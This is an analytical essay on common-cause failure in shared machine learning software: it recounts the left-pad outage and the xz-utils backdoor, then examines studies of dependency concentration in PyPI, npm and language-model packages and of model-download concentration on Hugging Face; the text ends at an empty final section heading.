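# Shared Machine Learning Libraries and Model Hubs as Single Points of Failure

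## What left-pad and xz-utils showed about shared software

Shared machine learning libraries are collections of reusable code that many separate AI systems run on, and model hubs are websites where developers download trained models. Companies rarely write this material themselves. For example, a firm that adds a chatbot to its website usually writes a small amount of its own code and takes the rest free from public sources, and its competitors often use the same pieces. A shared component is a single point of failure if its failure alone can make the systems that rely on it fail. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several systems fail together because they share a component.

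Software outside machine learning has had this problem for longer, and discussions of it usually focus on two cases. In March 2016 a programmer deleted a tiny JavaScript package called left-pad, and thousands of projects could no longer be installed. In March 2024 a database developer found a backdoor (a hidden way in for an attacker) in the compression software xz-utils, shortly before it would have reached a large share of the world's Linux servers.

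### One install command

Suppose a web developer typed `npm install babel` in early March 2016. Babel is a tool that translates newer JavaScript into older forms that more browsers can run. It is also a package, a unit of reusable code that other software installs by name and version. Packages are distributed through a site called a registry. The JavaScript registry is npm, which is also the name of the company that ran it and of the program the developer used. PyPI is the registry for Python, the language of most machine learning.

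The npm program downloaded Babel and read its list of the other packages it needed. These were Babel's direct dependencies, and Babel was their dependent. The program then downloaded those packages, read their lists, and continued until no list named a new package. One of these chains led to a package called line-numbers, which needed left-pad. That made left-pad a transitive dependency of Babel, meaning a dependency of a dependency. The developer had not asked for left-pad by name and had probably never heard of it.

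Each entry on such a list also gives a version, usually as a range. In npm's notation, `^1.0.0` allows version 1.0.0 and any later release before 2.0.0, so the same command run a month later can install different code. An entry can also specify one exact version, as the line-numbers package did when it required left-pad 0.0.3.

Dependency chains grew long because packages became small. Russ Cox, who led the development of the programming language Go, recalls in *Our Software Dependency Problem* (2019) that programmers once had to find and install each library by hand, which was worth the effort only for a large library. Automatic installers removed nearly all of that work, and people began to publish single functions. Cox gives the example of escape-string-regexp, a package of a few lines. In 2019, almost a thousand npm packages depended on it directly, and 30 percent of the registry's 750,000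 packages depended on it directly or indirectly. Few developers look at the full list of packages their program uses. *Can We Retain the Benefits of Transitive Dependencies Without Undermining Security?* describes a program with 20 direct dependencies that brought in 161 indirect ones. The essay argues that trust among people fades quickly from a friend to a friend of a friend, but a program relies fully on every package in its chain, so a flaw five steps down is a flaw in the finished program.

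### left-pad, March 2016

left-pad did one small job. Given a piece of text and a length, it put spaces or other characters in front of the text until the text was that long, which is handy for lining up a column of numbers. The function took eight lines. Its author, Azer Koçulu, had published it on npm along with 272 other packages, one of which had the name kik.

Kik was also a messaging app with more than 200 million users, and the company behind it wanted the name. When the two sides could not agree, the company turned to npm, which decided in its favour because people who typed `npm install kik` would expect something to do with the app. According to npm, this decision would have broken nothing, because under its rules the old package stays on the registry and the new owner of the name publishes under a new version number. Koçulu instead withdrew all 273 packages without warning the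 people whose code used them. npm was a party to the dispute and had reason to tell it this way, but the timing supports its account, since installs began to fail when the packages disappeared.

Shortly after 2:30 p.m. Pacific time on Tuesday, March 22, npm saw hundreds of failures a minute. An install generally succeeds or fails as a whole, so when the npm program followed a chain of dependencies to left-pad and couldn't find it, the entire command stopped with an error, whichever package the developer had asked for. Copies already installed kept working, but affected developers could not build their programs, meaning assemble them from their parts.

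Within ten minutes, a developer named Cameron Westland published a functionally identical package, which was possible because left-pad was open source and npm let anybody take over an abandoned name. But npm did not allow old version numbers to be reused, and Westland's copy was published as 1.0.0. This did not help projects that depended on left-pad through line-numbers, which required version 0.0.3. npm eventually restored the original from a backup, which it had never done before. The disruption lasted two and a half hours.

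Other volunteers claimed the remaining 272 names at about the same speed, some with copies of the old code and some with empty packages meant only to keep attackers from taking the names. For a few minutes, anyone could have published code under those names that other people's builds would fetch, at least in projects that accepted a range of versions. Line-numbers required an exact version, which prolonged the outage for its users but would have protected them from malicious replacements.

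npm apologised the following week and restricted deletion. Authors could still remove a version in its first 24 hours. After that they had to write to the support staff, who would refuse if the removal broke other people's installs, and if every version of a package did go, npm would hold the name with a placeholder. These rules would have kept left-pad online, as InfoQ (2016) pointed out. Later versions set a window of 72 hours, and in January 2020 npm (2020) let authors remove older packages without asking, provided that no public package depended on them, that they had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week and that they had a single owner. For anything else npm recommends deprecation, which attaches a warning to a package and leaves it installable.

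The check for dependents covers only packages on the public registry. If a company's private product depends on a package, that use does not count, and only the download limit can prevent the package's deletion. Rules for authors also do not prevent mistakes by the registry itself. In January 2018, npm removed a user by mistake and blocked all 102 of that user's packages, according to its *Incident report* (2018). Some of them had many dependents, and installs broke again.

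### xz-utils, 2021 to 2024

Lasse Collin started xz in 2005. It compresses files to about 70 percent of the size the older tool gzip does, and Linux kernel images and many software archives came to use its format. Other programs can call its core library, liblzma. By 2022 the software was mostly finished and needed little maintenance, but Collin was unpaid and could give it little attention.

In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent a small, harmless improvement to the project's mailing list. Tan sent more, and these also appear harmless in retrospect, according to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024). In April 2022 a "Jigar Kumar" complained that Tan's contributions were getting nowhere, although Collin had already accepted four of them. A "Dennis Ens" also complained. In June Kumar wrote that there would be no progress until the project had a new maintainer, the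 person with authority to accept changes and issue releases. Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do and that this was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens expressed sympathy and suggested that he hand it over. Many of the complainers' email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, not even in leaks of stolen data, and Cox thinks the complainers were likely fake identities created to pressure Collin.

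The pressure worked, and by the end of 2022 Tan could change the code directly. In March 2023 Tan built an official release for the first time, and two days later arranged for Google's automatic bug-hunting service to send its reports on xz to Tan as well. Tan's maintenance work throughout this time was real and useful.

In February 2024 Tan hid the backdoor among files that looked like test data, and on February 24 released version 5.6.0. Version 5.6.1 followed on March 9 with a revised backdoor. A necessary part of the attack existed only in the release archives that distributors download, not in the public repository where other programmers read the source. Collin has confirmed that Tan created and signed both archives. The signatures were therefore genuine, and checking them would have correctly shown that the files came from an xz maintainer.

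The backdoor targeted sshd, the server program that administrators use to log in to Linux machines remotely. It let the attacker run any command on an affected machine without logging in. The OpenSSH project, which writes sshd, does not use the compression library liblzma. But Debian and several other Linux distributions had modified sshd to work with systemd, the program that starts and supervises services. Their modified sshd loaded a systemd library, which in turn loaded liblzma. Arch, Gentoo and NixOS had not made this change, so the attack could not work there.

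Debian added xz-utils 5.6.0 to its development branch two days after release and to its testing branch on March 5. The backdoored software also shipped in the Fedora 40 beta. Tan lobbied a Fedora developer by email, new accounts with no other history pressed Debian to take 5.6.1, and on March 28 Tan asked Ubuntu to do the same. The attacker may have been hurrying because systemd's developers had just agreed to drop the link to liblzma, which would have closed the path the backdoor used, but this is speculation.

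On that same March 28, Andres Freund, who works on the Postgres database at Microsoft, privately warned the distributions. Freund had found the problem by chance. Over several weeks, logins on a Debian machine had used unusually large amounts of processor time, and a memory-checking tool had reported errors in liblzma. Refused logins had slowed from 0.3 seconds to 0.8. In the public warning the next day, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) wrote that the bad releases were not yet widely used and that the distributions that included them had done so mostly in pre-release versions.

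Cox writes in *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security* that with a few more months, the compromised sshd would have been running in sensitive places all over the world. The change to systemd might have limited that spread as distributions adopted it, but many would have shipped the older combination first. Cox estimates that two years of a competent engineer's time cost perhaps a million dollars and the attack code perhaps another million, for access that could be worth billions. What seems to be the first major attack of this kind was discovered by accident within weeks. Since attackers try to stay hidden, this suggests either great luck or that other attacks have gone unnoticed. Cybersecurity Dive reported that officials at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, concluded that so much should not depend on an individual maintainer, and that companies that use open-source software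 have an obligation to contribute money or developers' time to it.

### Unavailable, taken over, defective

Both events had causes beyond the popularity of the packages. The left-pad outage depended on a registry that let one author delete code thousands of others used, and on builds that downloaded their dependencies from that registry each time instead of using a stored copy. The xz attack depended on a tired maintainer working alone, a custom of letting contributors who did good work issue releases, release archives that differed from the readable source code, and distributions that linked a login server to a compression library.

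Cox argued in 2019 that popularity helps protect a package, because many users can notice its bugs and, if the maintainer leaves, one of them will probably step forward. left-pad fits this argument well, since Westland stepped forward in ten minutes. xz supports it only in part. Freund was the kind of user Cox described, but the attacker, Jia Tan, also appeared to be one. In 2018, an earlier attacker simply asked the maintainer of event-stream, an npm package, whether he would like to hand over the maintenance, and then added code that stole bitcoin from users of a wallet app. The code went unnoticed for two and a half months.

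A shared component can become unavailable, as left-pad did, or an attacker can take it over, as happened to xz. It can also contain an unintended bug. Cox treats attacks and unintended bugs as distinct problems that may need different solutions, and a contributor to the Atlantic Council's *The 5×5—The XZ Backdoor* (2024) describes CISA's work on open-source software in similar terms.

Accidental defects have also done a lot of damage. In 2014 researchers found that OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's web traffic, would answer a certain malformed message with pieces of the server's memory, sometimes including its secret keys. The bug, called Heartbleed, was a simple coding mistake. OpenSSL had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations, while an audit that would have caught the mistake might have cost $100,000. In 2021 a flaw came to light in Log4j, a Java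 package that records what a program does. Text in a certain format could make it download and run an attacker's code, and on a Minecraft server a chat message was enough. Most companies needed weeks or months to find out where they used Log4j and replace it.

Takeovers and honest defects need opposite remedies, so a team that never upgrades is protected from another takeover like Jia Tan's but exposed to another defect like Heartbleed. After a takeover, the safe version is an old one. Debian went back to xz 5.4.5, but even that release dated from Tan's time as maintainer, which shows how hard it can be to decide how far back to go. After an honest defect is discovered, users need to upgrade because the old version is dangerous. In March 2017 the makers of Apache Struts, a package for web applications, published a security fix. The credit bureau Equifax failed to find all of its servers that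 needed the fix, and attackers found them in May.

### The layers of an AI deployment

Any of these failures can occur at several layers of a deployed AI system. A company that rents a model from a provider runs only the upper layers, and the provider runs the rest. When a customer types a question into a support chatbot, the company's own application code determines what text to send to the model. Client libraries such as LiteLLM, which attackers later compromised, carry that text to wherever the model runs. A framework, most often PyTorch, provides the mathematical operations developers use to build and train models. The loader is library code that reads a model file and builds a runnable model from it. The weights are the learned numbers in that file, and a company that did not train the model itself has often downloaded them from the hub Hugging Face. An inference engine, such as vLLM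 or llama.cpp, runs the trained model and returns its answer. Hardware libraries, such as those in Nvidia's CUDA, carry out the arithmetic on the graphics chips.

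## How concentrated the machine learning package network is

Developers install client libraries, frameworks, loaders and many inference engines as ordinary packages from PyPI or npm. Researchers can use these packages' dependency lists to draw the network as a graph, with a point for each package and an arrow from each package to every package it depends on. A package is critical if its reach covers a large share of that network. Machine learning has popular packages, but it is harder to establish whether it relies on them more heavily than other software does, partly because there are several ways to measure reliance and they can rank the same packages differently.

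### Dependents, reach and betweenness

An example network has seven packages. Four applications, a, b, c and d, each depend on a loader, L, which depends on a utility, U. A fifth application, e, depends directly on U but not on L.

The simplest measure is the number of direct dependents. L has four (the applications) and U has two (L and e), so L ranks higher by this measure. Reach counts every package that needs a given one, directly or through others, and it ranks U higher. If U vanishes from the registry, L and e can no longer install, and a, b, c and d fail along with L. U therefore has a reach of 6, which is every other package in the network, and L has a reach of 4.

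Betweenness counts the pairs of packages whose shortest connecting chain runs through a given package. Four chains run through L, one from each of a, b, c and d to U, so L has a betweenness of 4. U has a betweenness of 0 because it depends on no other package, so every chain that reaches it ends there. Betweenness is good at finding packages that join otherwise separate parts of a network. Reach is better for finding single points of failure, because betweenness here gives the lowest possible score to the one package whose loss would stop all the others.

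A package's reach can far exceed its number of direct dependents. *An Empirical Comparison of Dependency Network Evolution in Seven Software Packaging Ecosystems* (2017) describes co, an npm package with 2,507 direct dependents and 51,497 indirect ones. More than half of the indirect dependents were at least five steps away, and their developers had little reason to know that co existed.

### The baseline from npm and PyPI

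*Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) measured each npm package's reach, the number of packages that depend on it directly or indirectly. In April 2018, npm held 676,539 packages, and the five with the greatest reach each had between 134,774 and 166,086 dependents, or 20 to 25 percent of the registry. Attackers also had many less prominent targets. The package event-stream, whose new maintainer stole bitcoin in 2018, had a reach of 5,466, and 1,165 other packages had at least as much.

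The same study also measured how many packages a developer must trust to install one. An average package declared 2.8 direct dependencies, but installing it meant trusting about 80 packages, including indirect dependencies. In any one graph, average reach and the average number of trusted packages must be equal, since both count the same pairs of packages from opposite ends. (The seven-package network has ten such pairs.) Zimmermann and colleagues make this point too, yet they report an average reach of about 230, so the two figures probably describe different subsets of npm. Neither average is a good measure of concentration, which depends on how unevenly reach is distributed among packages.

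One maintainer can control many packages, so the study also measured each maintainer's reach, defined as the combined reach of every package that person can publish. Of 199,327 maintainers, 391 each reached more than 10,000 packages. The study then modeled a hypothetical group of colluding maintainers, adding at each step the one who reached the most packages not yet covered. The first 20 maintainers together reached more than half of npm.

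PyPI, where most machine learning software is published, looked somewhat less concentrated than npm. *I Know What You Imported Last Summer* (Bagmar, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2021) applied the npm measures to 206,296 Python packages and followed dependency chains up to five steps. Each of the top five packages reached between 28,000 and 32,000 others, or 14 to 16 percent. However, only about 34,000 packages declared any dependencies in their PyPI metadata, and only those could be reached, so each of the top five reached more than four fifths of the packages it could. Percentages of a whole registry look smaller because most of its packages have no recorded dependencies.

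Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner (2026), in *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities*, used a much larger snapshot of PyPI, with 718,750 packages as of February 2026, to find where better or worse maintenance would matter most. They scored each package's recent activity from 0 to 10, then multiplied the possible change in that score by the number of packages affected, counting the package itself and those that depend on it. About 80 percent of the total effect came from 730 packages, or 0.1 percent of the snapshot. A package that depends on fifty of the 730 counts fifty times in the total, so this figure does not mean that the 730 reach 80 percent of PyPI.

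Of those 730 packages, 311 had a single maintainer, as xz did. The study counted any repository under a personal account as having one maintainer, so some of the 311 may have several regular contributors.

### A graph of language-model packages

In *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain*, Hu, Nie and colleagues (2025) built a dependency graph of language-model software alone. They searched PyPI and npm for keywords such as "LLM", "GPT" and "Chatbot" and found 54,393 packages. They then used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to filter out unrelated packages based on their descriptions, and human reviewers decided the uncertain cases. This left 13,486 packages, about three quarters of them from PyPI, with 28,704 dependencies among them.

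The network is sparse, apart from a few very popular packages. A quarter of the packages have no links to any others in the graph, and about 99.3 percent have fewer than five direct dependents. But openai, the client library for OpenAI's models, has 1,891 direct dependents, pandas, a general library for tables of data, has 1,864, and transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and running models, has 1,043. Hu and colleagues report that the five packages with the most dependents account for 37.3 percent of all "downstream chains", a unit they do not define. This figure presumably includes indirect chains, because the five packages average 1,207 direct dependents each and together account for only 21 percent of the dependencies in the graph.

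The openai package has a reach of about 2,485, or 18 percent of the graph, but another package may have a greater reach. The study also divides the graph into 2,571 trees, each made up of one package that needs no others and all the packages that need it. The largest tree contains 5,205 packages, so if the researchers applied their definition consistently, the package at the bottom of that tree has a reach of 5,204, or 39 percent. That package would correspond to U in the seven-package network, and openai to L.

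Next they traced 180 known vulnerabilities through the graph and counted the packages each could affect, layer by layer. Layer 1 presumably contains the packages that depend directly on the vulnerable one, layer 2 contains the packages that depend on those, and so on.

| Layer | Mean packages affected | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 3 | 59 |
| 2 | 142.1 | 5 | 1,043 |
| 3 | 237.8 | 31 | 580 |
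| 4 | 54.1 | 82 | 82 |
| 5 | 13 | 17 | 17 |

A typical flaw spreads to far fewer packages than the means suggest, and the paper's abstract gives only the means. At layer 2 the median is 5 and the mean is 142.1, so a few flaws in critical packages produce most of the total. At layers 4 and 5 the median equals the maximum, so at least half of the cases there have the same value. Several flaws in one package would have that effect.

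One of the 180 was a flaw in how older versions of transformers read untrusted data. The study reports that it affected 16 packages directly and 1,336 in total. The figure of 16 is hard to reconcile with the 1,043 direct dependents that the same paper lists for transformers. The maximum at layer 2 is also 1,043, so the layer numbering may be off by one. The total, which is easier to interpret, is about a tenth of the graph.

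### How far to trust those numbers

The keyword search is the most serious weakness in the study. A search for "GPT" will find packages that work with OpenAI's models, and many of those need the openai package. An instruction to provide platform names such as OpenAI and Hugging Face was accidentally left in the middle of a sentence of the paper, and it seems to have been used to generate the keyword list. The sampling method therefore probably inflated the number of packages that depend on openai and transformers, relative to the numbers for other packages.

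Leaving packages out may have had the opposite effect. The filter was meant to remove general-purpose tools, though it kept pandas, and such tools are often at the bottom of a dependency chain. In *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025) took 3,859 applications hosted on Hugging Face, read the list of required packages where an application had one, and followed every chain until it reached packages that needed nothing further. The most common depth was 7 steps and the greatest was 15. In the graph that Hu and colleagues built, the average tree is 1.59 steps deep and the deepest is 9. The two studies measured depth on different objects, but a difference this large probably means that the keyword-based graph leaves out the lower part of many chains and so understates the reach of small utilities like left-pad.

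The language model mislabeled some packages. When the researchers checked 270 by hand, 94.8 percent were labeled correctly, and at that rate about 700 of the 13,486 packages do not belong. The paper also reports some figures inconsistently. The share of trees with fewer than five packages is 72.38 percent in the abstract and 72.2 percent in the text, and the share of packages in the 100 largest trees is 77.66 percent in one place and 76.82 percent in another. The last two percentages must come from counting a package once for each tree it appears in, because a quarter of the packages belong to no tree, so the share of distinct packages could not exceed about 75 percent.

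A more confusing error is the inconsistent use of "in-degree", the number of arrows that point at a package. The methods section defines it as the number of packages that depend on the given one, but the results section uses it for the number of packages that the given one depends on. Langflow-nightly's reported in-degree of 19 therefore means that it has 19 dependencies, not 19 dependents. The figures for openai, pandas and transformers are unaffected because the text explicitly describes them as dependents.

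The study's list of "bridge" packages deserves less weight. It ranks packages by betweenness divided by their number of direct connections, and one of the top entries, language-model-toolkit, has two connections and therefore at most two direct dependents. Its position in the graph is unusual, but the score does not measure how many products would fail if it did.

### PyTorch in packages and in practice

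*Characterizing Deep Learning Package Supply Chains in PyPI* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2023) used PyPI's records from November 2021 to map the packages that depend, directly or indirectly, on the two leading deep learning frameworks, Google's TensorFlow and PyTorch. The TensorFlow network had 2,567 packages and the PyTorch network 3,278, out of 354,636 on PyPI. Each framework reached less than 1 percent of the registry, compared with 14 to 16 percent for PyPI's top packages.

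An earlier study of the two frameworks, by Tan and colleagues in 2022, relied on import statements, the lines in which a program calls for a package. Gao and colleagues found that this method missed 772 of 1,087 packages in a matched comparison. It also produced false links, because a project may import a package only in its tests or examples. In 27 of the 100 packages that Gao and colleagues inspected, the import did not correspond to anything a user would have to install. Their own method uses declared dependencies, which a package may never use. In their samples, however, 93.3 percent of TensorFlow dependents and 98.8 percent of PyTorch dependents did import what they declared.

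The figure of less than 1 percent is sound for what it measures, but it gives a poor idea of how many people use PyTorch, because most programs that run a model are somebody's own project or product and never appear on PyPI. *Empirical Evaluation of AI-Assisted Software Package Selection* (2025) counted imports in a collection of 798,669 Python scripts. The numerical library numpy appeared in 22.51 percent of them and torch, the package name of PyTorch, in 16.55 percent, almost twice the share of pytest, a standard testing tool. Another collection of scripts would give different percentages.

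Among people who build language models, PyTorch is close to universal. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) covers every package imported by the public code of 52 models. Of 482 packages, 60.1 percent appeared in only one repository and 11 percent in more than ten. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.63. A few packages, including json, os and torch (PyTorch), appeared more than 40 times each.

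Of these three, json and os are less of a concern because they belong to Python's standard library. The library comes with the language, so no package author can withdraw them from PyPI or hand them to a stranger. PyTorch lacks this protection because torch is an ordinary package on PyPI. Liu and colleagues counted 94 standard library modules among the 482, and these modules make up half of the frequently used packages. The sample is small and leans towards older research code, with an average starting year of 2021. It also covers only what each repository imports directly, so it doesn't measure reach.

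### More concentrated than other software, or about the same

| Network | Source | Packages in the network | Share within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm, 2018 | Zimmermann and colleagues | 676,539 | 20–25% for each of the top five |
| PyPI | Bagmar and colleagues | 206,296 | 14–16% for each of the top five |
| PyPI, 2021 | Gao and colleagues | 354,636 | 0.9% for PyTorch |
| Language-model packages | Hu and colleagues | 13,486 | 18% for openai |

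The language-model network looks about as concentrated as the general registries when measured by reach. The 18 percent for openai falls between the figures for PyPI's top packages and npm's. The 39 percent that the largest tree implies would be well above both, but it depends on an inference about how the researchers built their trees. It also comes from a network they selected by topic, and packages on one topic tend to share tools. A fair test would use the same method to compare the language-model packages with an equally large set on another topic, such as web development, but none of these studies did that.

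Usage data suggest more concentration in one layer. If more than three quarters of the language-model repositories import torch, a bad PyTorch release could affect most model builders at the same time, even though few PyPI packages depend on it. Hu and colleagues describe language-model software as more varied than older deep learning software, with no agreed core. Both findings can be true because they describe different groups of developers. Developers who train or modify models have mostly settled on PyTorch, while those who call a finished model over the internet may not need it, and their most common dependency is openai. However, no comparable count exists for other fields, and a survey of 52 web projects might also find one framework in most of them.

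The machine learning package network probably has the same pattern as other software, in which a few packages have enormous reach and most have none. Nobody has shown that it is more concentrated overall. Even a similar level of concentration creates a serious risk of common-cause failure, because in 2018, 20 npm accounts could reach more than half of all npm packages.

### What package graphs leave out

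A graph of declared dependencies covers only what package managers can detect. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) describes a reference system assembled from 48 open-source projects with documented use in production, including at least one for each job from collecting data to serving answers. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, and following these all the way down leads to 11,508 packages. Dependencies add almost four lines of code for every line in the projects themselves.

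Even that count leaves out graphics drivers, and it includes only direct dependencies for components written in C or C++. Much of the code that does a model's arithmetic is in those languages. Cesarano and Monperrus note that a driver update can change the numerical results of training and inference at the same time. A graphics driver is therefore a plausible common cause of failure across many AI systems.

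The package network also omits copied code, because a developer who pastes a function from another project doesn't declare a dependency. A later fix to the original does not reach the copy. Developers of inference engines have copied flaws from one another in this way.

Counting declared dependencies also exaggerates some risks. A flaw usually matters only if a program calls the affected function, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, and their graph cannot show whether it does. Tsakpinis and colleagues include optional dependencies, which many users never install. Packages also count equally, however many people use them. The deepest chain that *PyPitfall* (Mahon, Hou and Yao, 2025) found among 378,573 PyPI packages has 23 levels, but its author seems to have been using version rules to encode a Sudoku puzzle.

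Download counts are also an imperfect measure of use, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly and installs from stored copies are not counted. On PyPI, Tsakpinis and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.31) between a package's downloads and its PageRank, a score that is high when many important packages depend on it. A package can therefore be central to the network but have modest downloads, or the reverse.

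The graph's largest omission is the models that companies sell access to through an API, an interface that other programs call over the internet. The openai package mainly sends requests to a server and returns the answers. The graph includes its 1,891 direct dependents, but not the server's software or the model. If a provider changes the model or its servers fail, many applications can change or fail together without any change to a package. A customer can keep using the same version of the client library but, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out, cannot restore a model that the provider has stopped serving. The number of dependents is also an unreliable measure of how many applications depend on OpenAI, because other servers, including vLLM, accept requests in the same format.

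Applications that run their own models have a similar gap, because a list of required packages does not usually identify the model weights. Ma and colleagues could read packages from requirements files, but to identify models they had to rely largely on what users had written on Hugging Face. Only 2,008 of the 3,859 applications there listed the models they used.

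## How concentrated model hosting and base models are

Researchers use data from the sites that distribute models, mainly Hugging Face, to study which weights people use. Concentration can mean that one site hosts most models, that a few publishers receive most of the downloads, or that most derived models come from a few base models.

Suppose ten developers each publish a chatbot model on the same site. All ten models were fine-tuned (trained further) from the same base model, and each gets a tenth of the downloads. If the site goes down, nobody can download any of them. If an attacker takes over one developer's account, a tenth of the users are in danger. If the base model has a hidden flaw, all ten models may have it, and moving them to another site would not remove it.

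### HHI and Gini

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of market shares. Each of the ten developers has a share of 0.1, so their HHI is 10 × 0.1², or 0.10. The site they all use has a share of 1, so the HHI for hosting is 1.0, the highest possible value. Dividing 1 by the HHI gives the number of equally sized competitors that would produce the same score, which is ten for the developers and one for hosting.

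The Gini coefficient, which Liu and colleagues applied to imported packages, is the average difference in size between all pairs of participants, divided by twice the average size. It is 0 when all participants have the same share and approaches 1 when a few out of many have nearly everything.

| Example | HHI | Gini |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal publishers | 0.10 | 0 |
| The same ten, plus 990 with almost no downloads | 0.10 | 0.99 |
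| One host for everything | 1.0 | 0 |

The single host has a Gini coefficient of 0 because there is no other host to compare it with. The coefficient rises to 0.99 when 990 people upload models that hardly anyone downloads, even though users still depend on the same ten publishers. A site that lets anyone upload is therefore likely to have a high Gini coefficient, and HHI is the better guide to single points of failure.

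The Gini coefficient and HHI can also move in opposite directions. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports an overall Gini coefficient of 0.835 for business ties between AI companies. Both the coefficient and 1/HHI trended upward between December 2022 and June 2026. The paper describes both trends as growing concentration, but a rising 1/HHI means that HHI fell, which indicates lower concentration. The number of companies also grew, which can raise the Gini coefficient while lowering HHI.

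### One site for open models

Hugging Face hosted about 760,000 models in July 2024, when Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues collected the records of its whole catalogue for *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation, Supply Chain* (2024). By September 2026 it had more than 3 million, according to Huang's *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026). More than 18 million people and 200,000 companies were using the site by then.

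Stalnaker and colleagues name TensorFlow Hub, PyTorch Hub and Model Zoo as alternatives to Hugging Face, which they judge to have the widest reach. They do not estimate its market share, so they give no HHI for hosting. If Hugging Face handled 90 percent of open-model downloads, the index would be at least 0.81, however the other sites divided the rest.

### Who publishes the models people download

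*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyzed Hugging Face's internal download logs from June 2020 to August 2025. Four of the nine authors worked at Hugging Face. To limit the effect of repetitive automated downloads, the researchers counted at most one download per user per day. They also dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads. The remaining 851,000 of the site's 1.88 million models had 2.2 billion downloads, or 97.6 percent of the total. The data include only models that were still public when the researchers collected them, so any popular model that its owner had already deleted is missing.

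The main results also exclude downloads of any model more than a year old. Old models still get many downloads from software that makes no real use of them. For example, the inference engine vLLM downloads a small model called OPT-125M in its automated tests. The filter gives a better picture of what people choose to use, but it removes data relevant to a study of outages, since an automated test also fails if its model disappears.

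Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together received between 40 and 60 percent of downloads, and the top 100 developers received more than 90 percent. Then the image generator Stable Diffusion came out, and thousands of people published their own variations on it. By 2025 the three companies had only a marginal share, and the share of developers outside the top 20 had grown from 20 percent to more than half.

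Longpre and colleagues put the HHI in 2021 at about 0.3 for countries and 0.6 for developers, but the values are probably swapped. An HHI of 0.6 for developers would require one developer to have at least 60 percent of downloads, and the top three together had at most 60 percent. An HHI of 0.3 corresponds to between three and four developers with equal shares.

Concentration started to rise again in 2025. The study plots HHI and Gini for that year without giving exact values, but its list of leading publishers allows an estimate of the HHI. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, an account called lmstudio-community received 16.4 percent of downloads, the Chinese company DeepSeek 9.6 percent, an account called comfy 5.4 percent, and Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, 4.6 percent. The top ten together received 53.4 percent. The squares of those ten shares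 add up to 0.046, and all other publishers can add at most about 0.01. The HHI was therefore about 0.05, roughly what 20 publishers with equal shares would produce. Despite the rise, downloads were much less concentrated among publishers than in 2021.

The largest publisher on that list, lmstudio-community, specializes in repackaging other people's models, as do comfy and mlx-community. Together the three account for more than 22 percent of recent downloads. They convert models to other file formats and quantize them, which means storing each weight with less precision so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Debian and other Linux distributions repackage ordinary software in a similar way, and the xz backdoor relied on changes they had made to sshd. Someone who downloads a repackaged DeepSeek model has to trust both DeepSeek and the account that converted it.

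The estimate of 0.05 counts each download towards the account that uploaded the file. This is the right choice for studying takeovers, because an attacker who controls the lmstudio-community account can change what its users receive. For studying inherited flaws, each download should count towards the developer of the base model, as Longpre and colleagues do in some analyses. DeepSeek and Qwen would probably have larger shares under that method, because repackagers also distribute their models.

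These figures are proxies for use. A company that downloads a model once and serves a million customers counts as one download, and Longpre and colleagues recommend their data more for trends than for exact values. The data also leave out closed models, which customers can reach only through an API. Longpre and colleagues cite work by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue that attributes 80 percent of use and 95 percent of revenue to closed models. A failure at Hugging Face would thus directly affect the smaller part of AI use.

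### A few base models with many descendants

To trace model families, Ma and colleagues started from the 2,975 models that the applications in their sample used. A program looked up each model's recorded parent and children, then did the same for those relatives, and so on, finding 109,211 models in total. Of these, 98,436 (90.1 percent) descend from 161 base models.

This method favors large families. The search could reach only relatives of the models it started from, so a model with no recorded family got into the sample only if one of the applications used it. The sample left out most of Hugging Face's catalogue. Ma and colleagues also use "base model" for any model an application uses directly, and 42.8 percent of those are fine-tuned from another model. Some of the 161 may therefore descend from others, in which case there are fewer than 161 independent origins.

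Stalnaker and colleagues found 150 models in the entire catalogue with at least 100 direct descendants each. The most used was distilbert-base-uncased, a small language model with 5,240 direct descendants. The ten most used parents account for about 21 percent of all recorded links. They conclude that the ecosystem depends on more than a handful of well-known models, while Ma and colleagues stress how few foundational models there are. The two studies disagree less than this suggests, since both find around 150 models with large families.

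The recorded model families are also small compared with the reach of critical packages. The largest connected group in Stalnaker and colleagues' graph has 28,879 models, less than 4 percent of the total, while each of the top five PyPI packages reached 14 to 16 percent of that registry.

But the records are very incomplete. Only 117,245 of the 760,460 models, or 15.4 percent, have a base model listed. Some of the rest were not built from another model. For example, 5,660 models share the name ppo-LunarLander-v2, and most of these are probably beginners' exercises in training a program to play a simple game. Others do have a base model, but it isn't recorded. The fifth most used parent on the site was unsloth's llama-3-8b-bnb-4bit, which, judging by its name, is a compressed copy of Meta's Llama 3. It has no base model listed, so its 2,363 children appear to have no connection to Meta.

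Many existing base-model records are wrong or ambiguous. Stalnaker and colleagues could not match 2,501 references to any known model, and 675 models were listed as their own base. Another 16,477 references included a model's name but not its owner. For example, "roberta-base" most likely means Facebook's well-known model, but 39 other models had the same name. The researchers matched each of these references to the most popular model with that name, which may make popular families look somewhat larger than they are. Missing records have the opposite effect and are far more common, so families are probably larger than recorded.

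Both studies report chains up to 40 models deep. Stalnaker and colleagues found that a single owner had published 39 of the models in one chain, so the extreme case is probably one person's series of versions. The median chain had four models.

### What a descendant inherits

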